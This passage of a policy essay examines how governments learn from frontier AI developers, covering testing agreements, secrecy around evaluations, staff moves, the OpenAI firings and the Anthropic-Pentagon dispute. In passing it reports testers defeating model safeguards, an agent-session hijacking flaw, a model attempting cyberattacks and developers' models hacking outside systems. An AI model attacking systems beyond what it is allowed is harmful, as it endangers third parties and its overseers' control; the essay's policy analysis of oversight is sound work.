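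The board did not last long enough to do much else. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary ended every membership of the department's advisory committees, according to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). The department abolished the board in March. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (Department of Homeland Security, 2025) listed the board alongside panels on tribal security and academic partnerships. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) traces the decision to an order to cut "unnecessary governmental entities". Four of the most powerful people in AI therefore lost their seats as part of a general cut to advisory committees.

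In March 2026, Trump named members to his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. He has asked the council for a report on AI's risks, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Several members would profit from a reassuring report. Chief executives who meet a few times a year are also badly placed to pass on test results, though they are better placed to set an agenda.

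### People who move between companies and government

Governments gain more knowledge by hiring technical staff than by appointing an advisory board, because someone who has trained or tested frontier models can tell when a company's claims are implausible. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the federal centre that tests frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, used to work on governance at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and previously worked at OpenAI.

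People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that autumn, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI soon afterwards. The UK's appointments watchdog told Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after he left office. An official who hopes for such a job might treat a future employer leniently, but none of these moves is evidence that anyone did.

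The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) alleges that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser from March 2021 to June 2022, used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people call a conflict of interest. The connection to Anthropic is indirect, and the company did not release its first Claude model until 2023, after Matheny had left his post. A shared funder could explain why the staff and the company wanted similar policies, even if neither influenced the other.

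Having worked at a developer can also lose someone a government job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the testing centre. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. The department said Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials picked Chris Fall instead, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since then.

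### What developers give to government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

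The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on national security testing in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

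Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, testers can learn little about what it could explain to someone who got around the refusal, so they need a version without that training. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which developers cannot run alone because they do not have the government's secrets about weapons and cyberattacks. The government's knowledge in this area weakens the argument that officials must depend on developers for expertise.

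The tests have found vulnerabilities. In 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, as part of a longer attack, let an intruder take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's findings may be classified, so it may have found vulnerabilities that these reports omit.

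The UK institute has far more money than CAISI. Transformer says it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press says CAISI gets about an eighth of the UK budget. The figures differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and the Associated Press counts only its $10 million annual allocation. Both calculations put the UK budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

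Governments in both countries still depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. At a summit in the UK in November 2023, leading developers promised to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several of them, including OpenAI and Meta, had not yet done so. In the United States, neither frontier companies nor other federal bodies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements".

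### Who decides what the public learns

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that moved much of this work toward the security agencies (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It requires them to develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.

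A week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its report. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), arguing that open findings help other researchers and asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

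Some publication continued. In July, CAISI and the UK institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But in a letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complains that CAISI no longer reports on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had told it to study in its AI plan.

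The rules for testing are also secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the start date (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Senators had written in August to ask what process and standards the administration used to limit access to models, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026).

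The testers' independence has also become less secure. On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. The new version drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Senator Ron Wyden warned in an October letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that NIST was among the agencies whose findings could suffer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the testing centre, which had been renamed again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

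Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps hackers would help hackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the general results or the testing criteria. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the government could soften findings to please the technology industry. There is no sign that OpenAI asked officials to stop the reports, and it had called for a stronger CAISI just days before they did. But when the government publishes nothing, the public has to rely mainly on what each developer writes about its own model. Developers can benefit from this without having caused it, so this case would fail the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

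### What companies put in writing

Public comments are easier to study than meetings or secret tests. Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence in their comments than most other groups. The study covered 40 dockets from 10 agencies. A docket is the public file in which an agency collects responses, and each of these had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The team obtained 13,698 comments, using freedom-of-information requests for the few that agencies had not posted. They then removed attachments under two pages, mass-mailed duplicates and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664.

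Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. To check the results, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About four in five of the citations that Gemini extracted matched theirs, and it found between 81% and 90% of those they had marked. Such errors matter little to the comparison unless they affect some groups more than others, for example because companies tend to cite sources in formats that Gemini handles badly.

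Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. They estimate that a business comment of typical length contains about four citations. The table shows how other groups compare.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
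| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations making legal arguments. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was not peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

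These results count against the idea that officials learn most from companies, at least in formal comments. But "business" covers any company that commented, and most of the 709 business comments probably came from companies that do not train frontier models. Citations are also a poor measure of the knowledge a frontier developer could offer. An unpublished result from a failed safety test might be more useful to an agency than 20 journal citations, but the study would count it as zero. The study did not examine how commenters used their citations.

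Comments may also influence rules less than the effort put into them suggests. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Some of the most important federal decisions about AI in 2026 had no docket. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of company-specific interventions and voluntary frameworks, made outside the formal process and with few published standards.

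### What stays inside a company

Governments learned a great deal from developers' voluntary disclosures about the break-ins of summer 2026, including how badly some tests had been set up, but not what staff had said beforehand. On 29 September, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A regulator that had seen those warnings could have asked questions before the damage occurred.

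Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

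The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the independent evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs to protect some information, such as methods for disabling a model's safeguards, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Outsiders can't judge this case without seeing the messages. Either way, an evaluator that works by invitation depends on employees whom the company can dismiss. Existing law gives those employees limited protection. California's SB 53 covers certain safety staff who report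 dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but it does not mention outside evaluators.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Few companies had more official access than Anthropic. Amodei had sat on the Homeland Security board, the company's testing agreement dated from 2024, and the military was using Claude. In early 2026, talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions.

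The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and other frontier developers won new deals. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

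Politics may have mattered as much as the contract. In Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, Valerie Wirtschafter notes that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of seeking regulatory capture. The company had also opposed federal limits on state AI laws, and Amodei had stayed away from Trump's inauguration. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to flatter the White House, unlike nearly every other large technology company.

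A second confrontation followed in June. Trump's executive order had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Less than two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as effectively "a licensing regime" that could spread to other developers.

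The government's own testers had little influence on the outcome. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Officials at first said they would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around their safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Security experts said this might be impossible. The UK institute's record of defeating every system's safeguards supports their view, so a technically informed official would probably have proposed something else.

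After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls completely four days later.

A company that had captured its regulators would not have suffered either of these episodes. Having a model that the government wanted seems to have helped Anthropic most. In April, while the supply-chain label was still in force, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other developers may have concluded that refusing the government hurts a company, which could make them less willing to give officials unwelcome advice. Their advisory roles would then be less useful to the public as well as to the companies.

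### Getting the knowledge with less dependence

Officials need some of what developers know, but they can get it in several ways without letting developers write the rules. The table compares six safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it would add | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers with a legal right to examine models | First-hand results, including classified tests | Up to about $100 million a year, and possible delays to releases | Politicians can suppress or ignore the findings |
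| Federally funded research centres as assessors | Judgements from experts whom developers do not pay | Extra time and money for each assessment | The centres depend on the government for work |
| Licensed evaluators assigned by an agency | Regular checks inside each company | Fees, and staff to license and supervise evaluators | Few people are qualified |
| Mandatory disclosure | Incidents, internal test results and serious warnings | Compliance work, and a risk of leaking secrets | Companies can report vaguely or bury officials in detail |
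| Published contacts | A record of who met whom and what they handed over | A little staff time, and less candid discussion | Influence can move to informal channels |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Less reason to doubt officials' advice | Fewer experienced recruits | Former colleagues may still think alike |

Government testing costs little by the industry's standards. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, ten times its yearly allocation. Congress could raise the same amount without using taxes by charging five frontier developers $20 million each, which is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise funding to only $20 million but would put CAISI's duties into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline the centre. More money alone would not be enough, because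 a developer could still decline to hand over a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and Pentagon contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. But they might find it awkward to clear a model from a company that the Pentagon had labelled a security risk.

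Licensed evaluators could spend more time inside companies than a small government team can. The Great American AI Act would have required every frontier developer to have an evaluator licensed and overseen by CAISI, though developers could have ignored the evaluator's recommendations. Anthropic's leaked draft bill let developers choose their evaluators, but an agency could assign them instead. A newly assigned evaluator would have to learn an unfamiliar company's systems, which takes time and raises the fee. Many of the people able to do this work have worked for the developers they would be checking.

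Mandatory disclosure is probably the best place to start, because evaluators can't ask about problems they have never heard of. A useful rule would apply to models still in internal testing, which California's law did not cover in the summer of 2026, and would protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith. Companies would need a confidential channel for details that could help attackers. The agency would need enough staff to read the disclosures, or the rule could produce the information overload that Wagner describes.

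Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for contact between government and industry, drawing on efforts to restrain the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Senior European Commission officials already publish lists of their meetings, which let campaigners count the meetings held during the negotiations over the AI Act. A similar US register could have identified the business leaders who tried to influence the decision on Fable and Mythos. The register would be more useful if officials also had to publish any proposed wording they received, because a list of meetings does not show what anyone asked for. Companies would speak less freely, and some would phone instead, so the rule would have to cover calls.

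Strict limits on staff moves could do more harm than good. A ban on hiring from frontier developers would have kept Christiano, Leung and Irving out of government and left officials more dependent on what the companies told them. US law already bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and recruits can sell their shares to comply. A waiting period before former officials may lobby their old colleagues, like the one applied to Sunak, does the government little harm because it takes effect only after they leave. Such rules are also written down in advance, whereas Burns lost a job for reasons the government has never fully explained.
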